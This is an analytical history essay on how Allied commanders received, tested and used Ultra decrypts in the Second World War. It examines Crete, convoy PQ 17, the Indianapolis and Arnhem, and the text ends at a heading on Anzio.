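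At other commands the head of intelligence stood between the representative and the general. One representative, Adolph Rosengarten, at first saw the signals only after everyone else had read them, and the head of intelligence showed them to the general unsorted and without comment. Rosengarten kept records and plotted a map, and used them to show the head of intelligence that valuable information was being missed. He was gradually allowed to sort the signals and then to edit them, but never to brief the general. Another representative made no progress with an air intelligence chief who saw no value in Ultra, until the chief became a casualty of German fire.

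Not every recipient read the signals. About sixteen officers at the headquarters of General Alexander's 15th Army Group in Italy were authorised to see Ultra, and more than half of them were intelligence staff. Very few of the others, who included Alexander and his chief of staff, ever read an original signal. Instead, they heard a daily estimate at the nine o'clock staff meeting after everyone else had left. Alexander knew Ultra well and could see any of it, but in daily practice he relied on his head of intelligence, Brigadier Airey, to interpret it.

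### Brest and the prisoner count

In the late summer of 1944 the US Ninth Army had to capture the French port of Brest and contain the other coastal fortresses the Germans still held. Its Ultra representative, newly arrived near Rennes, went through the decrypts and told the commanding general and the head of intelligence that their estimate of the garrison at Brest was 50% too low. Within a week a count of prisoners proved him right. From then on, according to the NSA synthesis, Ultra "always had a receptive audience" at Ninth Army.

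Few tests of Ultra were as good as this one. The representative gave a figure in advance, and it contradicted what the staff believed from every other source, so he could not have got it by agreeing with them. The answer came quickly, and it came from prisoners, whom the staff could count without any help from Bletchley. (The synthesis does not make clear whether the garrison was half as large again as the estimate or twice as large, but either error is too big to put down to chance.)

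Few commands could test Ultra cleanly against their other sources, because representatives were using Ultra to correct those sources. When a Y staff reached a conclusion with Ultra's help, its agreement with Ultra was not independent confirmation. At Third Army, Koch avoided this by keeping Ultra from the officers who identified the German units facing the army. Wallace describes a morning when these officers announced that they had identified five divisions. Koch then pointed out to Patton that Ultra had located two of them a week earlier, two more three days earlier and the last one the day before. The same officers twice listed German divisions at the front that Ultra placed in Italy. Prisoners who had strayed to France from their old units had misled them, and they corrected the mistake a week or so later.

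Colleagues urged Koch to end this duplicated work, and many representatives elsewhere wanted the equivalent officers indoctrinated. Koch's policy wasted some labour and left wrong information in the ordinary summaries for days, but it let Patton regularly compare Ultra with the conclusions of people who could not have copied from it.

Airmen could check the intelligence against their own operations. Elwood Quesada, who commanded the IX Tactical Air Command, recalled in 1975 that German messages often reported the effects of attacks his aircraft had made in previous days and weeks. He knew where he had sent them, so a report of damage in the right place was also evidence that the source was reliable.

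### Persuading an airman to take precautions

At the end of 1944 Quesada's command had many indications that the German air force might attack, and the most serious came from Ultra. His policy was entirely offensive, and he wanted to remove the danger by attacking the Germans in an Allied operation called Riptide. On the strength of Ultra, his staff persuaded him to take defensive precautions as well. Fighters would fly over the command's bases at dawn, and combat pilots would join the anti-aircraft units there to help them tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

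Early on 1 January 1945 German fighters came over two of the airfields. Allied aircraft were already in the air and kept the Germans busy until other squadrons could take off. The Germans lost many aircraft, and the Allies had few casualties.

The NSA synthesis calls this result a clear consequence of Ultra. The patrols certainly produced it, but a cautious commander might have ordered them without Ultra, since other sources indicated the same threat. Ultra seems to have mattered because this commander was not cautious. The precautions also required few resources, and he could take them without giving up his own plan or being certain that the attack was coming. The fleet could have taken similar steps in June 1940 on a qualified warning.

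### Six months of French protests

The Allies kept Ultra from the French First Army, so it could judge the US Sixth Army Group's estimates only by results. According to the American representative at the army group, the French protested because the Americans estimated that the opposing German forces were about a quarter of the size of the French army. The French thought the Germans had about four times as many men as the French did. Taken literally, the two estimates differed by a factor of sixteen, though the representative may have been exaggerating for effect.

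The French had reasons to be suspicious. Agents kept reporting large German forces in the Colmar pocket, the area west of the Rhine that the Germans held until early 1945, and more across the river. Ultra contradicted the agents, so the army group could leave the US Seventh Army largely out of the fighting there and save it for a later offensive. The sources do not connect the agents' reports with the French protests, but the two probably overlapped. If so, French officers heard an ally say they needed less help, based on an estimate it would not justify. They might reasonably have wondered whether the estimate was low because that suited the Americans.

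After about six months the French began to have "a fair degree of confidence" in the estimates. The estimates had probably earned it, as the representative implies. But Sixth Army Group took over the French army in the autumn of 1944, so the six months ended around the spring of 1945, when the German army in the west was collapsing and low estimates of its strength would have started to look right anyway. No French account is available to settle the matter.

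Ninth Army came to trust Ultra within a week, partly because Brest tested it so clearly. Its commander also knew which source had been tested, so once the prisoner count had confirmed the intelligence, he could trust every later message from that source. A French general who found that one American estimate was correct could not tell whether the next one rested on the same evidence or on somebody's opinion.

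### What a run of correct warnings proves

An example with invented numbers shows how much a record of correct warnings should raise a commander's trust. Suppose his warnings come through a channel that is right either 90% or 50% of the time, and he thinks the two equally likely. The better channel is 1.8 times as likely to produce a correct warning (0.9 divided by 0.5), so each correct warning multiplies the odds that he has the better channel by 1.8. After five in a row, the odds are about 19 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

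Then a warning proves false. The better channel fails one time in ten and the worse one five times in ten, so the failure divides the odds that he has the better channel by five, to a little under 4 to 1, or about 79%. It takes three more correct warnings to bring the probability back above 95%. But the failure gives him little reason to stop listening, because the chance that the next warning will be right has fallen only from about 88% to 82%.

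A commander who starts out only 10% confident that the channel is reliable, perhaps because he disliked the last people who brought him secret intelligence, draws a very different conclusion from the same six results.

| Probability that the channel is the 90% one | Starts at even odds | Starts as a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 50% | 10% |
| After five correct warnings | 95% | 68% |
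| After one failure following those five | 79% | 30% |

The calculation assumes that the commander can tell whether each warning was right, but often he could not. A convoy commander who changed course and met nothing could not know whether U-boats had been waiting on the old route. A disguised warning to expect an attack before nightfall was also more likely to come true by chance than one giving the exact hour in the decrypt, so its success was weaker evidence of a good source. And if several ordinary sources had predicted the same event, as they had before 1 January 1945, a correct warning did little to distinguish a good channel from a poor one.

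The calculation also assumes that the channel stays the same, but a 90% record reflects the conditions in which the commander collected it. Ninth Army learned at Brest that Ultra was good at counting a garrison, which was much weaker evidence that it could predict a German general's next move. If the Germans changed a key or went back to using land-lines, five earlier successes would not show how the channel would perform afterwards. A recipient could at least anticipate the problem, because he knew what Ultra depended on. An officer who knew only that his headquarters was usually right would not learn of the problem until the headquarters got something wrong, unless someone there told him that this week's estimate was less certain than the last.

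Knowing the source mattered most when a commander had to interpret a lack of evidence in Ultra. Two days after the landings in southern France in August 1944, decrypts showed that the Germans were withdrawing. The commander of the US Seventh Army had to decide how far to pursue them, and judge whether they might attack his right flank from the Alps and cut him off from the coast. Ultra gave no sign of such an attack, so he chose to pursue. He changed the order of unloading on the beaches to put fuel and vehicles first, and sent an infantry division to reinforce the force already deep in the German rear. Together they blocked the Germans' escape route at Montélimar. The retreating army fought its way out but lost all its heavy equipment.

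He was relying on the absence of a message, and he could judge how much that meant because he knew the source. The Germans in France were on the move and had to use radio, so Ultra would probably have picked up some trace of a planned counter-attack. In December the Germans kept off the radio before attacking in the Ardennes, so the absence of messages did not mean that no attack was coming.

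## When secrecy left commanders unable to act well: Crete, convoy PQ 17 and the Indianapolis

Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who defended Crete in May 1941, was one of the first field commanders to receive Ultra. He had an outline of the German plan two weeks before the battle, but lost the island in twelve days. His son later argued that the secrecy rules had forbidden him to use what he knew. Secrecy also gets some of the blame for two disasters at sea: the destruction of the Arctic convoy PQ 17 in July 1942 and the sinking of the American cruiser Indianapolis in July 1945. The charge holds only if someone could have told the commanders a little more without endangering Ultra, and if that would have changed what happened.

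### The signals about Crete

The Germans overran mainland Greece in April 1941, and Crete was the obvious next target. General Wavell flew to the island on 30 April and gave the command to Freyberg, who had just arrived from Greece with part of his New Zealand division. Freyberg had about 42,000 men. Many had left their heavy weapons behind in Greece, and only about half were properly formed infantry. He had very few aircraft. The island had one main road, along the north coast, as Wavell explained in his despatch in The London Gazette.

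Bletchley's signals to the Middle East carried the prefix OL. The most important one about Crete, OL 2167, went out on 6 May, with its contents taken by Hut 3 straight from a decrypt of the same day. It reported that German preparations would probably be complete on 17 May. Parachutists would seize Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, the three places on the north coast with airfields. Dive-bombers and fighters would move in, more troops would land by air, and anti-aircraft units, further troops and supplies would follow. The next day OL 2168 added that the units and supplies in this final stage would come by sea, and that the Germans had probably assigned three mountain regiments rather than one.

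In OL 2170, also dated 7 May, a director of intelligence estimated how many men and aircraft the Germans could send. He hedged the estimate heavily and described his figures as the maximum.

On 11 May Brigadier Eric Dorman-Smith flew in from Cairo with the latest Ultra. The next day Freyberg's headquarters issued its own appreciation, a forecast of the attack for commanders down to battalion level. The staff said it was based on earlier German air attacks and on "Intelligence reports" about German forces in the Balkans, and told readers to burn it. Most of the hedging had gone. Ships "will commence to arrive" on the third day, and parachutists would be ready to fight within 12 to 15 minutes of jumping.

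OL 302 followed on 13 May. Churchill had insisted on it, and Bletchley's air section wrote it as a summary of German documents that a secret agent had supposedly obtained in Athens. In *The Battle of Crete 1941*, Lenihan (2015–16) compared these papers with the decrypts behind them and with the battle.

| | OL 2167, 2168 and 2170 (6–7 May) | Appreciation (12 May) | OL 302 (13 May) | What happened |
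|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutists | Up to 12,000 on the first day, in two sorties | About 500 at each airfield, then another 1,500 | About 12,000 | 9,530 men on the first day, in two sorties, some by glider |
| Troops landed by aircraft | First or second day | Perhaps 5,000, starting within half an hour | After the parachutists | None until the second day |
| Troops by sea | Second day | Third day | About 10,000, in about 12 ships | Two flotillas of small craft, which the Royal Navy destroyed or dispersed on 21 and 22 May |
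| Whole force | Not given | Not given | 30,000 to 35,000 | About 22,000, all by air |

Lenihan concludes that the signal closest to the decrypts was the most accurate and that much of the rest was educated guesswork, though nobody made this clear to Freyberg. He is a little hard on OL 2170, since 12,000 was a fair maximum for a day on which 9,530 men landed. But the appreciation was poor, and it was the version that battalion commanders read. Four days later Freyberg's headquarters sent them an intelligence report based on OL 302, which gave a figure of 12,000 parachutists. An officer comparing the two could not tell which figure came from a German order and which was a staff officer's guess.

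### How the Germans took Maleme

Freyberg had issued his plan of defence on 3 May, before any of these signals arrived. He told his sector commanders to place one third of the troops allotted to each airfield on or around it, and to keep the rest beyond the area the Germans would bomb first, ready to counter-attack. The troops at Maleme airfield were the 22nd New Zealand Battalion and some airmen, marines and sailors. Stubbs's *Indefensible?*, written for the RAF's journal to defend its airmen's reputation, counts 989 men there, 620 of them New Zealanders. Those 620 were less than a tenth of the New Zealanders in the sector, so the plan depended heavily on other battalions coming to help.

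Nobody guarded the far bank of the Tavronitis, the nearly dry river on the airfield's western side. On 20 May German gliders and parachutists landed there out of the defenders' sight and gathered for an attack. Elsewhere the first day went very badly for the Germans, who had more than 1,800 casualties.

Lieutenant-Colonel Leslie Andrew's 22nd Battalion held Hill 107, which overlooks the airfield. According to NZHistory's *The Controversies*, Andrew wrongly assumed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies, and withdrew that night to reach new positions before German aircraft returned at daylight. His brigadier, James Hargest, had told him, "If you must, you must". Hargest had also led the neighbouring battalions to believe that Andrew needed no help, so they did not carry out their orders to counter-attack.

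In the morning the Germans occupied the hill without a fight. Transport aircraft began landing at a rate of about 20 an hour, and in all they brought nearly 14,000 men to Maleme. Freyberg cabled Wavell that the position there was "less secure" than at the other airfields. Kurt Student, the German general who had planned the invasion, said after the war that an organised counter-attack that night or the next morning would probably have routed his exhausted men.

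Andrew did not receive Ultra, but he knew the essential point about the enemy. Every battalion had learned from the appreciation of 12 May that the German plan rested on capturing the airfields and would fail if the airfields held out. He withdrew because he did not know what had happened to his own companies, a few hundred yards away.

### Was Freyberg forbidden to act?

The best-known defence of Freyberg blames secrecy. His son Paul made it in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to The Spectator. He wrote that Wavell told the general about Ultra on 30 April but forbade him to mention the source to anyone on the island, or to act on Ultra alone. Most of the troops were then along the beaches rather than near the airfields. So on 12 May, by Paul's account, the general warned Wavell through Dorman-Smith that he could not hold Crete unless the rule changed, and Wavell replied the next day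 that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk Ultra.

The argument relies on two letters from Wavell. Freyberg's son Paul said that he had the first, dated 8 May, and that it made clear that Wavell had briefed his father about Ultra and told him to keep the source to himself. That letter supports the ban on talking, and it is good evidence against historians, including Hinsley, who thought that Freyberg had heard only the story about an agent in Athens. Paul did not say that he had the second letter, dated 13 May. The claim that Freyberg was refused permission to move his troops relies on his memory of events 22 years earlier, which he described to Paul shortly before he died in 1963.

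Bliss (2006), in *The Fall of Crete 1941*, is largely sympathetic to Freyberg but concludes that nobody can support or refute this exchange, because officers destroyed the secret papers after reading them. Paul Freyberg was not a detached witness. An NZ Herald reviewer who visited him in the 1980s to see the general's papers remembered his "obsession" with clearing his father of unfair blame.

Some evidence does support him. The official inquiry after the battle, under Brigadier Salisbury-Jones, mentioned an alternative plan for defending Maleme that nobody had carried out, and Lenihan accepts that Freyberg had prompted the reference. This shows that Freyberg wanted people to know he had considered another plan, but not why he dropped it.

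The cables from the time do not fit the story well. Paul Freyberg's biography of his father, as Lenihan quotes it, has the general knowing "for certain that Crete would be lost" once he had Wavell's reply. Yet in *General Freyberg to General Wavell* (1941), a cable of 16 May, Freyberg reported that he had finished his plans, had just toured the defences and had found the visits very encouraging. He may have been putting on a brave face for his superior, and he could not safely argue about Ultra in a cable that clerks would handle. But at the start of the month, within a day of taking command, he had been willing to tell Wavell and the prime minister of New Zealand that his forces were "totally inadequate".

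The dates also conflict with the biography, in which OL 302 showed the general that his troops were in the wrong place. Lenihan established from the file numbering that OL 302 left Bletchley on 13 May, so it cannot have prompted a message that Dorman-Smith took to Cairo on 12 May. The story could still be true if OL 2167 or Dorman-Smith's own briefing prompted the request.

### The rule in 1941

The 1944 regulations were explicit about cover, but the rule in the spring of 1941 is much less clear. Paul Freyberg thought it was extremely clear and very strict, and that only London could relax it. Hinsley wrote to him that his "feeling" was that the rules had been even stricter in 1941 than later, since commanders had fewer aircraft and prisoners to provide cover.

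Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Crete, remembered it differently. Lenihan quotes him as saying that MI6, which controlled Ultra, had not yet formulated security rules. Bennett also pointed out that General Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece only weeks before. In May and June the Royal Navy captured two German weather ships for their Enigma papers, apparently without cover. But Admiral Cunningham had sent out an aircraft as cover before Matapan in March. Practice evidently varied, and Bennett's examples are better evidence of this than Hinsley's feeling. But they do not show what Wavell told Freyberg, who could have received a stricter order than other generals.

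London was also divided. Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, did not want full Ultra to go to any headquarters below an army, in case the enemy overran it, and he threatened to resign if Churchill insisted. On 10 May they agreed that an officer would take the texts to Freyberg by air, and that Freyberg would give his orders "without explaining his full reasons". Churchill seems to have expected Freyberg to base orders on Ultra without saying why, which is evidence against an absolute ban on acting on it.

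If Wavell did refuse, his refusal did little to protect the secret. Every commander on Crete since November 1940 had thought the airfields likely targets, and British troops had practised for a parachute attack on Maleme. A German pilot who photographed more men there would have seen what he expected. Freyberg also had an Australian intercept unit on the island, which read low-grade German air force codes and reported transport aircraft moving to Greece. Those reports might have been enough to satisfy a rule against acting on Ultra *alone*. The rule did allow a British battalion to join the garrison at Heraklion on 16 May, because the army had arranged the move before the signals arrived. Paul Freyberg called this distinction arbitrary, and the Germans could not have noticed it because they knew nothing of the arrangements.

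So Wavell could safely have added a sentence telling Freyberg that he could do whatever a prudent general would do to defend an airfield even without Ultra. It is less certain that this would have saved Maleme. The troops Freyberg considered moving to the Tavronitis were Greeks at Kastelli Kissamou, fifteen miles to the west. According to Daniel Davin, New Zealand's official historian, they stayed there because on 13 May Freyberg and his divisional commander thought it too late to move them and get them dug in. On the first day of the invasion, these Greeks killed or captured an entire detachment of 72 parachutists. If they had left, the Germans could have landed at Kastelli unopposed and advanced on Maleme from behind.

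The plan to take men off the beaches was also based on a mistake. Dorman-Smith had brought word that no ships would arrive until the third day, but the Germans originally planned to land their first flotilla west of Maleme on the first day, and postponed the landing shortly before the invasion.

### Beevor's case that he misread the signals

A review of Antony Beevor's *Crete: The Battle and the Resistance* (1991) prompted the letter to The Spectator. Beevor thinks Freyberg had superb intelligence but misunderstood it because he was preoccupied with an invasion from the sea. In Bliss's summary of the argument, OL 2168 strengthened this fear by appearing to put three mountain regiments on ships.

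Beevor's most serious charge is that Freyberg misread a signal of 21 May, OL 389. It reported that the Germans planned an air landing to attack Canea and also, depending on the situation at sea, a landing from small ships. Beevor believes that Freyberg combined the two, expected an attack on Canea from the sea, and so delayed the troops who were to retake Maleme that night. Geoffrey Cox, who was on Freyberg's intelligence staff, later conceded that Beevor was probably right about the misreading, but did not think it had mattered.

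Freyberg had reason to worry about ships. OL 302 had reported that 10,000 men were coming by sea, and a flotilla did approach that evening before British warships sank it. Churchill and the Admiralty were still anxious about a seaborne landing several days later. Yet the counter-attack was the last good chance to recover the airfield, and two battalions began it late. NZHistory doubts that two battalions would have succeeded even if they had started on time, because fresh German troops had been landing all day.

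If Freyberg did misread OL 389, secrecy probably contributed. He was not supposed to discuss Ultra with his staff, and he had to destroy each signal after reading it. A second officer reading the same sentence might have asked whether the ships and the attack on Canea belonged together. Hut 3 could also have removed the ambiguity, without revealing anything more, by putting the two operations in separate sentences.

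### How much the signals could have done

Bennett at first trusted the signals firmly. In 1989 he wrote that Freyberg had possessed a complete outline of the German plan a fortnight before the attack, which is true of OL 2167 but not of OL 302. He explained the defeat by saying that a commander needs "force as well as foreknowledge". By 1996 he was more cautious, noting that Bletchley had read a random selection of German messages and that both the people producing Ultra and the generals using it were new to the work. He defended Freyberg against the charge of being obsessed with the sea but still blamed him for the gap west of Maleme. Hinsley also became more cautious. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge he recalled that people at Bletchley had felt for the first time that commanders had misused their work, and he added that they had possibly been wrong.

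Lenihan goes furthest, believing that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra because Freyberg's predecessors had already identified the places to defend. There are only three Ultra signals he can be certain Freyberg received, because orders, reports or Freyberg's behaviour match them. On 20 May the decrypts contained nothing about the German losses at Maleme. On 21 May Hut 3 learned that the Germans considered the airfield usable and the land west of it clear, and sent this to Cairo with a note that Freyberg had not been informed. The message could have gone to Crete in the same cipher as OL 302 at no greater risk. By the time it was ready, early in the afternoon, Freyberg could see from his headquarters the transport aircraft landing.

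His argument is convincing about the battle itself and less so about the preparations. An outline of the enemy's plan was valuable even to a general who had guessed most of it, because it confirmed his guess. But it did not show which airfield mattered most. Student chose Maleme as his main point of entry only after the first day's failures elsewhere, so no earlier signal could have warned Freyberg of that decision.

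But the danger to the secret was real. On 24 May Bletchley could not reach Crete by the usual route, and somebody apparently sent a signal by a less secure one. The Germans intercepted it and could read that it came from a "most reliable source", but they went on using Enigma.

The airfield was lost most directly because Andrew withdrew and Hargest failed to help him, and neither had much to do with Ultra. Leaving the Tavronitis unguarded made the loss easier, and secrecy may partly explain that. Bletchley could have helped most by adding a few words to each signal to separate what the Germans had written from what British officers had guessed.

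### Convoy PQ 17

PQ 17 left Iceland for northern Russia on 27 June 1942 with about 35 merchant ships carrying tanks, aircraft and other supplies. Commander Jack Broome led the close escort from the destroyer Keppel. Rear-Admiral Louis Hamilton was nearby with four cruisers, and Admiral Tovey's battleships were hundreds of miles to the west. The commanders feared the battleship Tirpitz, which was in Norway and could have sunk both the cruisers and the convoy. By the evening of 4 July German aircraft had fatally damaged three merchant ships, but the convoy was in good order.

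That evening the Admiralty sent three signals in 25 minutes. At 9.11 it ordered the cruisers to withdraw westward at high speed. At 9.23 it ordered the convoy to disperse and make for Russian ports because of a threat from surface ships. At 9.36 it signalled "Convoy is to scatter." The first and third signals were marked Most Immediate.

Hamilton and Broome each concluded that Tirpitz was about to appear, because nothing else seemed to explain such urgent orders, and each signal sounded more alarming than the last. Broome told the merchant ships to scatter, then took his six destroyers to join the cruisers, expecting a battle. Hamilton led the cruisers and destroyers away to the west.

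They had misread at least two of the signals. The Admiralty wanted the cruisers to go fast because U-boats were gathering on their route home. The third signal corrected a technical term, changing "disperse" to "scatter". Ships that disperse break formation and proceed separately to their destination, while ships that scatter fan out at once on different courses. Neither officer could have worked this out from the wording of the signals.

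Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had made the decision in London. He knew from decrypts that Tirpitz had reached Altafjord, in the far north of Norway, that morning, and that her destroyers had orders to refuel. If she had sailed soon afterwards, she could have reached the convoy in the early hours of 5 July, but he did not know whether she had sailed.

Norman Denning, who followed German surface ships in the Operational Intelligence Centre, thought Tirpitz had not sailed. The Germans had told their U-boats that no German ships were in the area, and had not warned them to expect any. There was none of the radio traffic that had accompanied an earlier sortie, and the submarines on watch off the coast had seen nothing. By Denning's later account, Pound asked whether he could give an assurance that she was still at anchor. Denning was confident but could not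 give one. He expected new decrypts within hours, but Pound did not wait for them. Tirpitz was still in harbour. She came out on the afternoon of 5 July and turned back the same evening, because aircraft and U-boats were already destroying the scattered ships.

The Germans sank 21 more merchant ships, bringing the total to 24, and 153 merchant seamen died. The lost cargo included about 430 tanks and 210 aircraft.

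Secrecy did not cause the order to scatter. Pound knew the source, and Denning, who understood it best, was there with him. Pound gave almost no weight to the lack of any sign that Tirpitz had sailed, although Denning had good reasons to think she could hardly sail without leaving some trace. Having lost the battle cruiser Hood a year earlier, Pound may understandably have wanted certainty, but Ultra could seldom provide it.

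Before giving the order that evening, the Admiralty had sent Hamilton an Ultra signal about Tirpitz's arrival in Altafjord, so he knew roughly where she had been that morning. It had then told him to stay with the convoy because further information might arrive shortly. When the three signals came, he assumed this information had arrived.

The Admiralty could have corrected Hamilton with one more sentence, "No evidence that Tirpitz has sailed", sent in the cipher it had used for Ultra only two hours before. Broome did not receive Ultra, but a disguised version would have been enough for him, such as a warning that German heavy ships *might* sail that night. Air reconnaissance had already found Tirpitz's berth at Trondheim empty, so such a warning would not have revealed the source. In the early hours of 5 July the Admiralty told Hamilton that it did not know whether the German ships had left,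 but by then he was far to the west, and the destroyers stayed with him.

With that sentence, Broome might have kept his destroyers near the merchant ships and even regrouped some of the merchant ships, but he could not have protected them all once they had scattered. Hamilton might also have questioned the order, though that is harder to imagine of a rear-admiral in 1942.

A convoy commander who received a new course to avoid U-boats only had to steer it. When Broome received the order to scatter, nobody had told him what to do with his destroyers. To obey sensibly he had to guess the reason for the order, which he got wrong.

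### The Indianapolis

In July 1945 the cruiser Indianapolis delivered parts of the first atomic bomb to the island of Tinian. She then went to Guam and left on 28 July for Leyte, in the Philippines, without an escort. Shortly after midnight on 30 July the Japanese submarine I-58 hit her with two torpedoes, and she sank in about twelve minutes. Perhaps 300 of the nearly 1,200 men on board went down with her. The rest spent four days in the water, because no one ashore noticed that she was overdue. An aircraft on patrol found them by chance, and 316 survived.

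By late July American codebreakers knew that four Japanese submarines had left on patrol, and that I-58 was heading for the waters west of the Marianas, which the cruiser would have to cross. A few officers at headquarters on Guam knew this. Commodore James Carter, of Nimitz's staff, met the ship's captain, Charles McVay, the day before he sailed and did not mention it. Captain Oliver Naquin, the operations officer for the Marianas, did not pass it to the office that planned the ship's route.

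McVay's routing papers did list a few recent reports of possible submarine contacts, but captains in the Pacific saw such reports all the time, and they often turned out to be nothing. He asked about an escort and was told he did not need one. His orders let him decide when to zigzag. He did so by day, then stopped on the evening of 29 July when the sky was overcast, leaving instructions to start again if it cleared. The moon came out around the time I-58 surfaced and its crew saw his ship.

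He also did not know about the destroyer escort Underhill, which had sunk on 24 July after an attack by another of the four submarines. The sinking was several hundred miles north-west of his route, but it showed that Japanese submarines were still attacking in the Philippine Sea. Hundreds of American sailors had seen it, and the Japanese knew of it too.

Of the three cases, the Indianapolis was the one in which a warning would have been easiest to send. The Pacific regulations allowed disguised warnings, and the Navy could have attributed this one to direction finding, as it did in the Atlantic: *Enemy submarine estimated on or near your route*. With so many American ships and aircraft in the theatre, the Japanese would hardly have been surprised that a commander knew of a submarine.

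So the rules did not keep the warning from McVay. The officers who knew the secret did not tell the routing office, which did not know there was anything to ask for. Carelessness late in a war that was nearly won probably explains part of this. Secrecy made the carelessness easier, since nobody outside the small circle of recipients could notice that something was missing from the routing papers.

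It is hard to say how much a warning would have helped. McVay might have kept zigzagging after dark, but Mochitsura Hashimoto, who commanded I-58, later said that zigzagging would have made no difference. A warning might also have got McVay an escort, which would have made an attack riskier. An escort would almost certainly have saved many of the men in the water, because it would have reported the sinking and begun picking them up that night.

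The Americans had a second chance to help them when Hashimoto reported by radio that he had sunk a battleship, and codebreakers read the message soon afterwards. Japanese commanders often exaggerated, and apparently nobody checked the claim against the positions of American ships. People cleared to read the message could have done that without revealing it to anyone else, and the crew of a search aircraft would have needed only a position.

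In December 1945 a court-martial convicted McVay of hazarding his ship by failing to zigzag. The Navy brought Hashimoto from Japan to testify, but the court heard nothing about the decrypts, which were still secret. It therefore judged McVay's decision by the routine reports in his routing papers, without learning what other officers on Guam had known. McVay killed himself in 1968. Records made public in the 1990s showed what the Navy had known about the submarines, and in 2000 Congress resolved that he should not be blamed for the loss of his ship.

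## When commanders ignored, misused or relied too much on Ultra

At Crete and in the Philippine Sea, officers did not know something that other officers knew. In most of the cases below, the commander had the message and knew its source, and things still went wrong. Critics have accused these men of ignoring Ultra, misusing it or trusting it too far. Such charges are easy to make in hindsight, so it helps to ask in each case whether the person deciding knew the source, whether the message was right, and whether knowing more would have changed the decision.

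The answers affect who deserves blame. An officer who dismisses a story from prisoners makes a smaller mistake than one who dismisses a German order he knows is genuine. A commander who believes a correct decrypt and loses may have been wrong about something the decrypt did not cover. If he would have done the same with perfect information, the fault was in his plan.

### Arnhem, September 1944

In the first week of September 1944, Field Marshal Montgomery's 21st Army Group was chasing a beaten German army through Belgium. Montgomery wanted airborne troops to seize the bridges over the Maas, the Waal and the Lower Rhine, so that General Miles Dempsey's Second Army could drive across them into Germany. On 4 September he chose Arnhem, in the Netherlands, for the last crossing. His first plan, Comet, used only the British 1st Airborne Division.

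The next day Bletchley decrypted an order for the parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions that were not fighting to rest and refit in the area of Venlo, Arnhem and 's-Hertogenbosch. A signal decrypted on 6 September placed the 9th at Arnhem, along with the headquarters of II SS Panzer Corps, which commanded both divisions. *Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a study published by the Ministry of Defence, traces what happened to this news.

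Montgomery, Dempsey and Montgomery's head of intelligence, Brigadier Edgar Williams, could read Ultra. Corps and divisions received a version attributed to prisoners and other sources. On 7 September Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who commanded the British airborne corps, told senior officers of 1st Airborne that the SS corps might be refitting near Arnhem. The division's intelligence summary that day placed a "broken" panzer division with about 50 tanks north of the town. The warning therefore did reach 1st Airborne, although Pegasus Archive, a website on the battle, repeats the common belief that the division heard little about the SS divisions because the Allies had to protect Ultra.

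Accounts also differ on whether First Allied Airborne Army, Browning's superior headquarters, had access to Ultra. *Operation Market Garden*, a British government booklet, states that it did not. Ritchie writes that it did, but that it often lacked the other intelligence needed to make sense of Ultra. He is probably right, since the army's Ultra representative left an account of his work there.

Dempsey took the news seriously, writing in his diary that the Germans seemed determined to hold the area of Arnhem and Nijmegen. He proposed crossing the Rhine further south, at Wesel, but Montgomery insisted on Arnhem. The British Chiefs of Staff supported Montgomery because an advance there might cut the supply lines to the launch sites of the V-2 rockets, which began to hit London on 8 September. Montgomery and Dempsey compromised by adding two American airborne divisions, and on 10 September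 Market Garden replaced Comet. Ultra therefore did influence the plan, which many accounts of how Montgomery ignored it leave out.

After that the warnings faded. On 12 September the head of intelligence at First Allied Airborne Army visited Belgium and found the staffs there playing down reports from Arnhem. The next day's summary at 1st Airborne still said there might be one or two battered panzer divisions in the area. The summary of 14 September, written in light of his visit, argued that the Germans were so short of men that every unit able to fight must be at the front. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to take the Arnhem bridge, remembered hearing of the SS corps during the planning of Comet but not afterwards, and he did not consider it in his plan.

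Lathbury's case shows that disguising the source of intelligence could do harm. As far as he could tell, a newer assessment had replaced a report from prisoners. If he had known that the report was based on a German order, he would have had good reason to ask where the two divisions had gone.

Dutch reports also alarmed Major General Kenneth Strong, Eisenhower's head of intelligence. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, went to Montgomery and suggested landing a second division at Arnhem. Smith recalled that Montgomery "waved my objections airily aside".

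The landings began on 17 September. Of roughly 10,000 men who fought north of the Lower Rhine, about 2,400 came back across it. The decrypts had correctly located the SS corps, but they did not show how well its remnants could still fight. Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had misjudged this. But the SS corps was only part of the reason for the defeat. According to Ritchie, there were hardly any tanks near Arnhem on the first day, and most of those that fought there came later from Germany or other fronts. He thinks that how quickly the Germans turned trainees, garrison troops and stragglers into fighting units probably mattered most, and the intelligence could not have predicted that.

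Williams had reasons for his optimism. A unit might not have carried out an order given during a rout, and divisions that needed to rest and refit were plainly weak. No more Ultra about the corps at Arnhem arrived after 6 September. But Dutch resistance reports from 11 to 14 September gave him the confirmation he lacked, and the last of them placed the 9th SS at specific locations just north-east of the town. The CIA's *The Battle of Arnhem* concludes that the planners knew of the SS corps from three kinds of source and dismissed it as much weakened. Howe (2010), in *American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe*, blames inflexibility for the decision to go ahead. Williams told a reviewer for The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the Germans always punished mistakes, such as a spearhead pushed out too far. The reviewer adds that the Allies had already learned this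 in the Mediterranean and Normandy.

The air photographs of tanks near Arnhem, made famous by the film *A Bridge Too Far*, are weaker evidence against the planners than the decrypts. Major Brian Urquhart, Browning's intelligence officer, showed them to Browning, who was unimpressed. Urquhart soon lost his post, ostensibly on medical grounds. In 2014 a photograph taken on 12 September turned up in a Dutch collection. Ritchie identifies the tanks in it as old models that probably belonged to a training regiment, which had moved south before the landings. Browning therefore had a better excuse for doubting the photographs than Williams had for doubting the decrypts.

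More intelligence would probably not have changed Montgomery's mind, because two senior officers who knew the evidence had already told him their objections. Other commanders did use Ultra that contradicted good news. In early 1945, after the Germans lost the Saar triangle, most sources suggested that two of their armies had practically ceased to exist. According to the NSA synthesis, Ultra tempered this optimism and prepared the commander of Sixth Army Group for the new lines the Germans soon formed.

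### Clark at Anzio, 1944

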